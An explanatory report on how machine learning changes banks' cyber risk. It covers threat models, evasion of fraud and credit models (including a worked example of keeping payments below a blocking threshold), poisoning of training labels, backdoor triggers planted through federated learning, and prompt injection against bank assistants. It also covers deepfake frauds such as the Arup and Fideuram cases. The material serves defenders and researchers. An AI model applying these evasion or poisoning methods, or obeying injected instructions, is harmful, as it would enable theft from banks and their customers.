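# Cyber risks that machine learning adds to banking

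## How banks use machine learning and how it changes a threat model

Cyber risk in banking is the danger that someone steals money or data through a bank's computer systems, or stops those systems from working. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them, adds to that danger. Banks now use trained models to help decide which payments go through and who gets into an account, so an attacker can profit by deceiving a model. Attackers also use AI themselves, and many banks rent their models and computing power from the same few companies.

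### Where banks use machine learning

More than 85% of the large banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) use AI in some form, according to the ECB speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026). The established uses are fraud detection and credit scoring. A fraud model scores each payment by comparing it with past frauds while the customer waits. A credit model estimates the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 13 banks that use AI for these purposes. The banks relied mainly on decision trees, chains of simple questions about the applicant or the payment, and used neural networks mostly against fraud. None reported using generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) for credit scoring, and the ECB lists development time, cost and trustworthiness among their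 reasons.

Banks use generative AI in other areas. Machado names coding and IT maintenance, contract review, and customer support. Banks also use models to check identity, for instance by comparing a new customer's face with a passport photo, and to monitor their own networks for signs of an intruder.

In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey of 352 financial firms for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 75% had at least a pilot AI project in software engineering and 74% in customer support, compared with 57% in fraud detection and 54% in credit risk. Adoption is probably lower at the average bank, because firms volunteered for the survey and more than half were fintechs. In customer support, for example, 82% of fintechs reported at least a pilot project, compared with 67% of established institutions.

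How much the models may do on their own matters more for security than how many firms have them. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, surveyed banks, insurers and investment firms about this for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can plan and carry out a series of actions with little human input. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to have agents starting payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes within a year. For now, then, a financial firm's agent will seldom be able to send money by itself if a criminal takes control of it.

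### A threat model for an online payment system

A threat model is a structured account of what a bank has to protect, who might attack it and how, and what defenses the bank has. For example, it might cover an online payment system, in which a customer opens the bank's app, logs in, and enters a payee and an amount. The bank's server then checks the balance, updates the ledger, and sends a payment order to the network that links the banks.

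The most obvious asset a bank has to protect is its money. It also has to protect the accuracy of its ledger, its customers' records and its ability to make payments. A bank whose payments stop for two days can be in serious trouble even if thieves have stolen nothing.

Attackers differ in what they want and how long they will wait for it. A petty thief with one stolen password wants to empty one account right away. An organised gang may spend months trying to reach the bank's own funds. A hostile state may prefer disruption to theft, and a dishonest employee already has access to the bank's systems. A control that defeats one of them can be useless against another. For example, a code sent to the customer's phone may stop the petty thief but not an employee who can edit the ledger.

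Entry points are the places where an outsider's input reaches the system. Here they include the login page, the server that receives the app's requests, staff email, and the connections suppliers use to maintain the bank's software. The bank places controls along the routes from these entry points to its assets. It may cap payments to new payees, require two employees to approve large transfers, separate office computers from payment servers, and keep copies of the ledger offline. An analyst then traces every route and checks which controls an attacker would face.

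Some of those routes run through people and others through faulty software. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it writes a fix, or *patch*, and tells its customers about the flaw. A *zero-day* is a flaw the maker does not yet know of, so no patch exists and the bank has to rely on its other controls.

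The *time to exploit* is the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attack that uses it, and the *patch time* is how long after disclosure the bank takes to install the fix. Suppose the first attack comes two days after disclosure and the bank needs seven days, because it has to test that the patch will not stop payments. The bank is then exposed for five days. It can shorten that gap by patching faster, but this leaves less time for testing.

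### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder usually has to move beyond the first computer they reach, because it rarely holds the money. Security staff describe these later steps using ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains and bases on observed attacks (MITRE, 2026). A tactic is the intruder's goal at a given moment, and a technique is a way of reaching it.

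MITRE updates the catalogue as attackers change their methods. Version 19, from April 2026, has fifteen tactics for company networks. It replaced Defense Evasion with Stealth, which covers hiding from the bank's defences, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling them (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The table groups all fifteen tactics into broader stages and applies them to the payment system.

| Stage | ATT&CK tactics | In the payment example |
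|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Reconnaissance, Resource Development | A gang finds out who runs payments at the bank and sets up its own servers |
| Getting in | Initial Access, Execution | An employee opens a false invoice, and the gang's program runs on that computer |
| Gaining a hold | Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access | The gang makes sure it can return, then acquires passwords and wider rights |
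| Avoiding the defenders | Stealth, Defense Impairment | It disguises its activity or switches off the alarms |
| Spreading | Discovery, Lateral Movement | It explores the network and moves towards the payment servers |
| Directing and finishing | Command and Control, Collection, Exfiltration, Impact | It sends instructions from outside, copies customer records, and alters or blocks payments |

Real intruders skip and repeat steps, so the order is only a guide. Banks use the catalogue to check whether they would detect each technique and where in the sequence they could still interrupt the attack.

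*Lateral movement* is when an intruder moves from one machine to others inside the network. *Breakout time* is how long the intruder needs to get from the first compromised machine to another, which is roughly how long defenders have to contain the breach to one computer. The security company CrowdStrike put the average at 29 minutes in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026). The note also uses the term *blast radius* for the greatest damage a breach could do. Separating parts of a network reduces the blast radius, because an intruder who controls the office computers still cannot reach the ledger.

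### The same system with machine learning added

A bank can put a fraud model between the customer's request and the ledger. The model scores each payment, and the bank holds back those that score above a threshold. Any such model will flag some legitimate payments and miss some fraudulent ones, and changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day and 200 of them are fraudulent. If its fraud-detection model wrongly flags 1% of honest payments, it holds up about 10,000 a day, which few banks would tolerate. The bank raises the threshold for flagging a payment until false alarms fall to 0.1%, or about 1,000 a day. At that setting, the model might catch 140 of the frauds and miss 60. A criminal who works out what the missed payments have in common can make more like them, and the software's maker can't patch this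 because there is no bug to fix. This is an *evasion attack*, in which someone shapes an input so that a trained model misjudges it.

Machine learning also makes training data an entry point for attackers. Banks retrain fraud models on past payments, including some made by criminals. In a *poisoning attack*, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model later makes mistakes. Singh and colleagues report that none of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops let a model keep learning by itself after deployment. That prevents the quickest form of the attack, in which each false example would change the model at once, but corrupted records can still be in the data when staff next retrain it. The sample is small, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

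An assistant built on a language model gives attackers a way to use ordinary text against a bank. A conventional program keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles, but a language model receives both as text, so it may treat words in an outsider's message or document as a command. Security researchers call planting such words *prompt injection*. The harm depends on what the assistant can access. An assistant with access to customer accounts can disclose far more than one that only answers questions about opening hours.

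Coding assistants help a bank's programmers produce more software. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance argues that the volume of this code and the speed at which it is written make manual review less and less effective. The flaws that reviewers miss are conventional vulnerabilities, which the bank can find and patch if it has the people to do so.

Machine learning also lets attackers automate some of their work. Much of an intrusion is slow work, such as reading about a bank's staff, writing a believable email or searching code for flaws. Suppose that preparing an attack on a small bank costs a gang €20,000 in skilled time, and that one attempt in fifty succeeds and brings in €500,000. The average return is €10,000, half the cost, so the gang has no financial reason to attack. If AI cuts the cost to €2,000, the attack becomes profitable at the same odds. The bank then has to add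 that gang to its list of likely attackers, even though the bank itself has changed nothing.

### Three kinds of added risk

These changes fall into three kinds, and it helps to keep them apart because a bank needs a different remedy for each.

Attackers can deceive or corrupt a bank's fraud models, identity checks and assistants, or make them reveal data. The risk grows with the authority the bank gives its models, and the bank can lower the risk by reducing that authority.

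Criminals can use AI to attack any bank, including one that uses no machine learning itself. Many firms expect this risk to grow. DIGIT reported that 57% of respondents in the British survey rated the present risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years. These figures are opinions, not counts of attacks.

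An attack or technical fault at one supplier may cause many banks that rely on it to fail together. Machado observes that generative AI often comes from a few large providers and relies heavily on cloud computing. In Britain, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, although the two surveys covered different sets of firms. A bank can prepare a substitute for its own use, but it cannot reduce other banks' dependence on the same provider.

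The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the G7 countries' finance ministries and central banks on cybersecurity, had published a similar classification a year earlier. Its September 2025 statement separated the ways AI could amplify existing cyber risks from attacks that exploit weaknesses in AI itself. The first category included personalised phishing messages and deepfakes (fabricated voices, images or video of real people), faster searches for exploitable flaws, and malicious software that alters itself to escape detection. The second included data poisoning, prompt injection, and leaks of sensitive data through public AI tools. The statement's examples did not include evasion of a bank's own fraud model.

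The group treated dependence on suppliers separately. It wrote that an incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many institutions, and that the damage would depend on how critical the service is and how easily a bank could replace it. The group also noted that defenders can use AI to spot anomalies in a network, recognise new patterns of fraud and help staff decide which patches to install first.

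The statement offers banks questions to ask themselves, such as whether they vet their data sources and whether their incident plans cover attacks on AI, but it sets no rules. Most of its warnings about attackers describe what AI "could" or "may" do, and it gives no estimate of how often any of this happens.

### New risks, or old ones faster

Specialists disagree about how much of this is new. For Adrian and colleagues, the main concern "lies less in new types of cyberattacks" than in scale. AI lets attackers find and use flaws faster, more often and against more targets at once, and banks share so much software that one flaw can expose many of them. They therefore recommend familiar remedies: divided networks, strict access control, tested recovery plans, and defences that work at machine speed. Their evidence that AI is speeding up attacks is weaker than their conclusion requires, because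 the 29-minute average covers attackers in general and doesn't establish how much of the speed comes from AI.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Meets Wall Street* that threats to financial AI exploit the way models learn and reach decisions "rather than implementation bugs", and that attackers often use the same legitimate channels as customers. Their survey sorts the attacks into seventeen subtypes. Six corrupt a model's training or updating, four deceive a model in use, and seven target the workflow around it through prompt injection or faked identities. Errors may also spread, because one model's output triggers further automated steps and can later become training data.

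However, they searched for such attacks and excluded cybersecurity studies that had no machine learning component. They also concede that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real financial conditions. A bank cannot infer from a long list of possible attacks how often criminals would choose one over a stolen password.

The two positions overlap more than their wording suggests. Adrian and colleagues accept that weaknesses in AI systems can give attackers new ways in. They also note that advanced models can find flaws in old or specialised code written in languages that few human attackers know. A bank whose old software had been safe mainly because few attackers could read it would see this as a new risk, rather than a faster version of an existing one.

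The two views call for different remedies. If AI only accelerates known attacks, a bank can deal with most of the problem by patching sooner and containing intruders better. But if models bring weaknesses of their own, even a fully patched bank can lose money when its model misclassifies a payment or its assistant follows an instruction it should have ignored. The cases that best distinguish the two views are therefore attacks that needed neither a software flaw nor a stolen password, and that the older threat model's controls would not have stopped.

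## Payments crafted to deceive a fraud-detection model

A criminal who has broken into a customer's account still has to get a payment past the bank's fraud model. The criminal can choose the payment's details to evade the model, or first poison the past payments the model learns from. The same methods work in principle against models that compare faces or monitor a network for intruders.

### How a payment stays below the threshold

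A fraud model turns each payment into numbers, called features, and combines them into a score that the bank compares with a threshold. Some features describe the payment itself, such as its amount and time of day. Others summarize past payments, such as how much the customer has sent to the same payee in the past week.

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, divide the features according to what a criminal can do with them. The attacker controls some, such as the amount, and knows others without being able to change them, such as the card number. The rest are mostly totals and averages from earlier transactions, which the attacker can't see. The attacker's problem is then a constrained optimisation, a search for the best choice that respects certain limits:

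maximise *a* by choosing *c*, subject to *s*(*c*, *k*, *u*) < *τ* and *c* ∈ *F*

Here *c* stands for the features the attacker controls, including the amount, *a*. The known features are *k* and the unknown ones are *u*. The model's score is *s*, and *τ* is the blocking threshold. *F* is the set of payments the bank's system would accept as valid, so the amount must be positive and no larger than the balance.

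Because *u* is hidden, the attacker has to guess the score. A careful attacker would multiply each amount by its chance of passing. A €2,900 payment that passes 60% of the time is worth €1,740 on average, more than the €1,425 from a €1,500 payment that passes 95% of the time.

A toy model illustrates the constraint. It scores each payment as half the amount in thousands of euros, plus 1.5 if the customer first paid this payee within the past week, plus 1 if the payment is at night. The bank blocks any payment that scores 3 or more.

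| Payment to a new payee | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €4,000 at night | 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5 | Blocked |
| €4,000 by day | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | Blocked |
| €2,900 by day | 1.45 + 1.5 = 2.95 | Passes |
| A second €2,900 by day, scored on its own | 1.45 + 1.5 = 2.95 | Passes |
| The same second payment, scored on the week's total to that payee | 2.9 + 1.5 = 4.4 | Blocked |

The most a criminal can send to a new payee is just under €3,000 by day and just under €1,000 at night, so waiting until morning raises the limit by about €2,000. If the model scores each payment separately, the criminal can also repeat the payment until the account is empty. In the last row, the bank has replaced the single amount with the total sent to that payee over seven days, which stops the second attempt. However, if the payee stopped counting as new after the first payment, the second would score only 2.9 and pass.

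The criminal wanted €4,000 but has only €2,900, and can send less than €100 more to the same payee that week. The criminal also had to wait until daytime, and the customer might have noticed the break-in before then. Sending the rest elsewhere would require another account to receive it. But the new feature also affects honest customers. Someone who pays a builder a €2,000 deposit on Monday and €2,500 on Friday now scores 3.75, and the bank blocks the second payment.

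### Experiments on payment models

Most techniques for computing inputs that deceive a model come from image recognition, where an attacker can alter any pixel. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes a gap in research and practice in how to apply them in other fields. They are difficult to apply in banking because the attacker submits a payment, while the model evaluates features that the bank has computed from that payment and many earlier ones. A standard technique may generate a combination of totals that no real series of payments could produce.

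In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) imitated customers' spending habits, using data from one of Italy's largest banks. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) tested six fraud detectors on about a million transfers from one banking group. The transfers were all legitimate, so the researchers added artificial frauds designed with banking experts.

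The simulated attacker could see a month of each victim's payments and make transfers in the victim's name, as a criminal could with malware on the victim's device. It trained a substitute for the bank's model on an old set of bank data, tested each planned payment on the substitute, and sent only those the substitute did not flag.

In the most lucrative scenario, the attacker aimed to take five payments of €15,000 from each of 320 customers and knew nothing about the bank's model. Logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the toy score, let through 98% of the attacker's payments. The system the bank actually used let through 75%, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, let through 62%. Knowing which features the bank used, or having its training data, made little difference. Only an attacker with complete knowledge of the model could evade every detector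 every time.

Even with a 62% success rate per payment, a criminal risks being caught because a single flagged payment can expose the whole attack. The random forest detected the attack on 68% of the victims, but the simulated losses were still €8.1 million, half the €16.2 million under logistic regression. Carminati and colleagues considered the method very risky for a real criminal, who would also need closely guarded bank data.

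Lunghi and colleagues built an attack that needs neither stolen data nor a view of the victim's past payments. Their program uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust each payment based only on whether the bank blocked earlier ones. On artificial card transactions, a random forest and a neural network had caught ordinary fraud about equally well, at 82% and 81%, but the program got past the neural network far more often. With the customer's and the shop's past totals hidden from the program, 24% of its first 300 payments passed the forest and 80% passed the neural network. Across 4,000 payments, the rates were 28% and 97%.

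The forest's advantage was smaller on real card payments from 2013. When the attacker could control only a quarter of the features and half were hidden, 64% of 4,000 payments got past the forest.

The attacker can lose a card with each failed payment, because the bank may block the card too. At a 28% success rate, 4,000 attempts would include nearly 2,900 failures, and few criminals have that many cards. The program also counted any accepted payment as a success, whatever its size, so its results give no estimate of how much money it could steal.

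An attack prepared on one model can sometimes deceive another. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Foka and colleagues, who altered card payments until a logistic regression model caught 56% of frauds instead of 92%. The same alterations were 94% effective against a random forest. The altered features were anonymised mixtures of the original ones, which no cardholder can set directly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how similar the two models are than of what a criminal could do to a bank that relies on running two different models side by side.

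### Loan applications, where the attacker needs no stolen account

The payment attacks all start with a stolen card or a compromised account, so a bank that prevents those thefts also prevents the evasion. A loan applicant needs neither, because applicants supply the credit model's input themselves when they fill in the form. People lied on loan forms long before banks used machine learning, but small changes that a human reader would think unimportant may sharply change a trained model's output.

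Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured in *FraudBench* how much the apparent danger depends on the rules of the test. They attacked a neural network trained on loans from Lending Club, an American platform on which individuals lent to each other. First they let the attack change any field, then discarded impossible records, such as loans whose instalments did not match their size and term. This left 3.7 successful attacks on average. Next they made the attack search only for possible records and change only fields that a borrower controls. With the same limit on the size of each change, an average of 2,832.3 attacks succeeded.

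On a set of online card payments, by contrast, most of the successful attacks stopped working when the attacker could change only the fields a criminal controls. A bank could therefore be falsely reassured by a test that only discards impossible records, or needlessly alarmed by one that lets the attacker change every field. The attacker in these tests had full access to the model, which outsiders rarely have.

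Some lenders also assess customers by their purchases. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021), Fursov, Morozov and colleagues studied a model that predicts loan defaults from a client's card history. A client can't change past purchases but can add new ones. The researchers trained a substitute model on separate data and used it to choose six purchases to add. The real model then kept its original prediction for only 44% of clients, or 64% when the substitute had a different design. In a related test, the size of the added purchase hardly mattered, so the attack would be cheap.

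Purchases added in this way were also easy to spot. A second model, trained to recognise them, was right at least 98% of the time on the default data.

The other common defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers craft deceptive inputs and train the model on them with the correct labels. Zeng, Bi and colleagues found it the strongest defence they tested. Trimming unusually large or small values was unreliable, which makes sense because an attacker who wants to pass as an ordinary customer will avoid such values.

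Adversarial training works best against the attacks its developers thought of. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained three types of credit model against four attacks, each limited to fields an applicant can change. Training against one attack based on the model's mathematics helped against similar attacks but did little against random corruption of the same fields. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection and preserved accuracy on ordinary applications. A bank that has tested its model against a single attack may therefore overestimate how safe the model is.

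### Poisoning the record of past payments

When a fraud model misses a fraudulent payment, the bank's database lists that payment as legitimate. Unless someone corrects the entry, the next round of training trains the model to classify similar payments as legitimate. An attacker who repeatedly evades the model can therefore poison it without access to the database.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated an eight-week attack of this kind on 30 victims at an Italian bank. In the simulation, the bank retrained its models every week or two, and the attacker sent larger payments over time. Without full knowledge of the bank's model, the attacker stole between €42,000 and €388,000 on average, depending on the model and the attacker's strategy. The bank eventually detected the attack on 53% to 91% of victims, often after several days of thefts.

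Not all of this was due to poisoning, because the attacker had planned to raise the amounts anyway. In the simulation, the bank also protected a customer only after its model flagged a payment. But a customer who has lost thousands of euros will usually complain, and the bank can then stop the attack and correct its records. The simulated losses are therefore probably higher than those a bank would see if it acted quickly on complaints.

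Paladini and colleagues also tested a version of adversarial training. They altered honest payments to resemble the attacker's, then added those the model failed to flag to the training data, labelled as fraud. For one type of tree-based model, this almost completely stopped attackers who had limited knowledge. However, the number of false alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. For a model that learns from analysts' feedback, the defence sometimes made the thefts worse.

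Someone who can change the labels directly can do more damage. Zeng and colleagues report that when Kure and colleagues (2025) reversed 5% of the labels in a set of insurance claims, the share of frauds their model caught fell from 88% to 47%. At a bank with a million payments a day, 5% would mean 50,000 false labels daily. An outside criminal could hardly produce that many through missed frauds, but a dishonest employee or a compromised labelling contractor might. Where staff start each retraining themselves, as at the banks in the ECB's workshops, they can check the labels first.

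Banks can train a fraud model together through *federated learning*. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own customers' data and sends a central server only the proposed changes to the model's internal weights. The server combines the proposals and sends back the result. Keeping the data at each bank protects customers' privacy, but it also prevents the server from checking the data behind a proposal.

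Suppose ten banks are adjusting the weight that the model gives to new payees. Nine propose raising it by 1, and the tenth, which an attacker controls, proposes lowering it by 9. The average change is zero, so the attacker has cancelled out the other nine banks. If the server uses the median instead, the weight rises by 1.

An attacker can get around such filters with small changes that push in the same direction every round. Zeng and colleagues describe how Xie and colleagues (2024) used this method to reduce jointly trained models to random guessing. A subtler attack preserves the model's general accuracy but plants a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with Lending Club data and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The trigger can keep working after the malicious participant has left the group. To attack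 real banks this way, however, someone would first have to control a member of the group, which is much harder than stealing a card.

### Live banks and the record of real attacks

These success rates may not carry over to a working bank. Every payment in a public dataset already has its final label, but a bank's customer may take weeks to notice a fraud and report it. That delay helps the attacker, because the model can go on missing similar payments in the meantime.

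Changing the rules and retraining the model make these attacks harder. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a pattern that fools a model today may fail after the next update, so an attacker who needs thousands of attempts to find one may have little time to use it. FraudBench, like many such tests, treats its data as a fixed set of records and does not account for these updates.

Human review is harder to assess. Carminati and colleagues assumed that a bank's analysts could inspect about 1% of payments. Analysts see only the payments the model flags, so a crafted payment, unlike an altered photograph, doesn't have to look natural to a person. But an analyst who investigates one flagged payment can find earlier crafted payments that the model missed.

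The data are also limited. Some are simulated, and the real card payments from 2013 are anonymised, so researchers cannot tell which features a criminal would control. Carminati and colleagues used real transfers from only one bank, and they warned that their tests may understate how well real systems work, because banks have more data and retrain regularly. The experiments are therefore more useful for choosing between models and defences than for predicting losses.

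The experiments all used simulated attackers, and there are few, if any, documented cases of criminals using a substitute model or a learning program to get past a live bank's fraud detection. Criminals do use cruder methods, such as splitting a theft into several smaller payments, which Carminati and colleagues describe as typical. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research that found most fraudsters seem to ignore the cardholder's habits when they first use a stolen card. Banks' loss figures can't show how common the more sophisticated attacks are, because a payment designed to pass looks the same in the records as one that passed by luck.

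## Cloned voices and faces used to authorise payments

Criminals can steal from an account without breaking into it by tricking someone authorised to use it into sending the money. The login, the device and the approval are then all genuine, so a fraud model can detect the theft only from the payment itself. Fraudsters posed as bosses, lawyers and relatives long before computers existed, but generative AI now lets them copy a particular person's voice or face as well.

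### The Arup video call

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The South China Morning Post reported that the message asked for a secret transaction. According to China Daily (2024), the employee had doubts. A call to the finance chief on the number in the company directory would probably have ended the fraud before Arup lost anything.

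Instead, the employee joined a group video call in which every other participant was fake. The police believe the criminals made the video beforehand from public recordings of the finance chief, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024. The employee became less suspicious after seeing what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. A recording can't answer questions, so asking one would have been a second chance to expose the fraud. But the fake finance chief gave instructions and left in a hurry. In The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, a police inspector explained that fraudsters like to pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them.

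The criminals sent further instructions by instant message. Within about a week, the employee had made 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), to five local bank accounts. Checking with headquarters in London before the first transfer could have prevented the fraud. Even after the transfers began, Arup could have limited the loss by having a second person confirm each new payee with London. If the transfers were of equal size, stopping after the third would have saved HK$160 million. Dezeen reported that the employee discovered the fraud only after raising the matter with headquarters.

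Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the theft "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), and said that nobody had compromised the company's systems. The criminals therefore needed neither a software flaw nor a stolen password. However, a phone call or a second approver would also be a sensible precaution against a forged letter, so the case is weaker evidence of a new kind of risk than its fame suggests.

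### What cheap imitation changes

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned banks about such frauds in his April 2025 speech *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity* (Barr, 2025). Criminals need only a short recording to imitate someone's voice, because a voice-cloning model has already learned from many other speakers how voices vary. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) points out that interviews, conferences and company videos supply recordings of people in public positions. These people can often order large payments.

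Deepfake tools also take little time or money to use. After the theft, Greig tried to make a real-time deepfake video of himself with open-source software, which took about 45 minutes. The result wasn't very convincing, but a criminal could spend more time on it.

Barr argued that the economics favour the attacker, who loses little when an attempt fails, while a bank can lose a great deal when just one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of 0.5%, this chance is about 5% for ten attempts and 92% for 500.

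The calculation applies better to a criminal who phones strangers than to one who attacks a single bank, because the bank's staff can warn each other after the first few calls. SmarterArticles' *The Three-Second Theft* (2026) describes a retiree in Florida who handed over $15,000 in cash after hearing what sounded like her daughter crying on the phone. The caller had told her not to tell the bank what the money was for, which made it harder for staff to recognise the fraud.

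### Fideuram, where the gang deceived both approvers

The largest known case at a bank was a targeted attack. On 23 February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message in the name of Intesa's chief executive about the urgent and secret purchase of a foreign bank. The message came from a number the chairman didn't know, but its tone and references were familiar. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) cites a Milan court's seizure decree for the details.

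The chairman then heard from a man claiming to be a partner at a large law firm. The chairman knew the real lawyer, and Il Post reports that the voice on the phone sounded like the lawyer's. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the callers had copied it with AI (*AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, 2026). The impostor also supplied a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead.

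A bank normally expects a second official to catch a mistake like this, but at Fideuram both officials were relying on information from the same gang. The head of finance had also received a message, from someone posing as the company's chief executive, saying that the chairman would be in touch about confidential transfers. When the chairman did get in touch, his request seemed to confirm the message.

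Fideuram sent €95.18 million in eleven transfers over three days. On the third day, according to Williams, the Portuguese bank Banco BPI warned Fideuram that the payments it had received looked suspicious. Reuters' sources said Fideuram spotted the irregularities itself. Fideuram recovered €42.6 million from Hong Kong, and the authorities froze €13.1 million in Portugal. That leaves about €39.5 million missing by Williams's account and €36 million by Reuters'.

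It is hard to establish how much the cloned voice contributed, because the gang also had forged documents, inside knowledge and foreign accounts ready to receive the money. Fraudsters were already using the same story before voice cloning was cheap and widely available. Williams describes a ring whose members posed as executives and obtained more than a million dollars for what they said were confidential deals, including secret takeovers. An American court sentenced one of them in 2018.

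Milan prosecutors are investigating two more frauds with cloned voices besides the one at Fideuram, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026). In one, a bank manager approved about €24 million of transactions in May 2026. The other cost a smaller bank about €2 million. Investigators have not linked the three cases.

### Voice checks, face checks and new accounts

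Some banks identify customers by voice over the phone. The bank converts a recording of the customer's speech into a set of numbers, called a voiceprint, and compares each later call with it. Suppose the bank accepts any caller who scores at least 80 out of 100 for similarity. The customer usually scores 90, but only 81 with a cold, and a good clone scores 86. A threshold high enough to stop the clone would also lock out the customer when they have a cold. Voice cloning is an evasion attack in the sense that it gets a false input past the bank's model, although the criminal imitates the customer instead of studying the model.

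A voice is also a weak credential because anyone can copy it from a video, and the customer cannot replace it like a stolen password. Barr noted that the customers most valuable to criminals often have the largest digital presence and may also be the least willing to put up with extra checks.

Face checks, which banks rely on when someone opens an account remotely, have a similar weakness. The applicant photographs an identity document and then films their own face, and software compares the two. The criminal doesn't have to fool anyone who knows the victim. In August 2023, Hong Kong police broke up a gang suspected of using stolen identity cards and face-swapping software to apply for online loans, according to Lo in *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate*. The gang's applications over about ten months involved only HK$200,000, a thousandth of the Arup loss.

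A false account can cause more damage than one bad loan, because criminals can use it to receive stolen money. The Arup employee, for instance, paid into five local accounts, although there is no public evidence that anyone opened them with a deepfake.

A *liveness check* tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, for example by asking the applicant to turn their head. It can defeat a photograph or a prepared recording, but it is less reliable against software that generates a fake face in real time. The bank also has to make sure that the video comes from the applicant's camera.

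Supervisors have raised the problem but have not prescribed a solution. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's questions for financial firms included whether their identity systems could resist impersonation and AI-enabled fraud. The group also suggested that AI could help detect deepfakes when customers prove their identity. Barr likewise recommended facial recognition and voice analysis, but warned that banks' existing voice checks might become vulnerable. Both pieces of advice make sense if a bank treats a matching voice as one piece of evidence that is never sufficient on its own to authorise a payment.

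### How often people and software recognise a fake

People correctly identify deepfakes only 55–60% of the time, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025). Guessing would score 50% if half the clips in a test were fake. Test scores are only a rough guide to how well employees detect deepfakes at work. People in a test usually know that some clips are fake, whereas the Arup employee saw what appeared to be colleagues. But an employee can ask a question or phone someone, which a person judging a clip cannot.

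The World Economic Forum also warns that detection software consistently lags behind the tools that make deepfakes. A detector learns from existing fakes, so its error rate may rise when a new generator leaves different traces. Even a good detector would produce many false alarms, because cloned voices are rare among a bank's calls. Suppose a call centre receives 50,000 calls a day and five use a cloned voice. A detector that catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 2% of genuine callers would flag about 1,000 customers a day while catching four or five clones. The bank could ask those customers for a second proof of identity, but it couldn't refuse to serve them all.

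Official figures give little idea of how common these frauds are. Hong Kong police began to count deepfake frauds separately in 2023 and had recorded three by the end of May 2024. The Arup case accounted for about 98% of the money involved. The legislator whose question prompted these figures had cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city within a year. The figures may differ partly because police record only cases that someone recognises as deepfakes and reports.

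Barr said in a speech that deepfake attacks had risen twentyfold in three years, but the figure came from Signicat, a company that sells identity checks, and referred to attempted fraud, which can include attempts that failed. Some of the rise could come from better detection. Barr also cited a 2024 survey in which just over 10% of companies reported deepfake fraud attempts. That figure also does not show how many companies lost money.

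The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first reported AI-enabled fraud as a separate category in April 2026, according to SmarterArticles. Because the category relies on complaints, it misses victims who don't report the fraud or never learn that the voice was synthetic. It may also include calls from human impersonators that victims mistook for AI.

Ordinary fraud statistics may not show how common cloned voices are either. *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*, from the police-run Anti-Deception Coordination Centre, lists 8,621 cases of telephone deception, 6.3% fewer than in the previous count. That is some evidence against a general surge in phone fraud, but cases involving cloned voices could have risen even as the total fell.

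Banks may also have reasons to keep quiet. The Fideuram theft became public seven months after it happened. The chairman had resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and Fideuram gave no further explanation at the time.

### Controls that work even against a perfect fake

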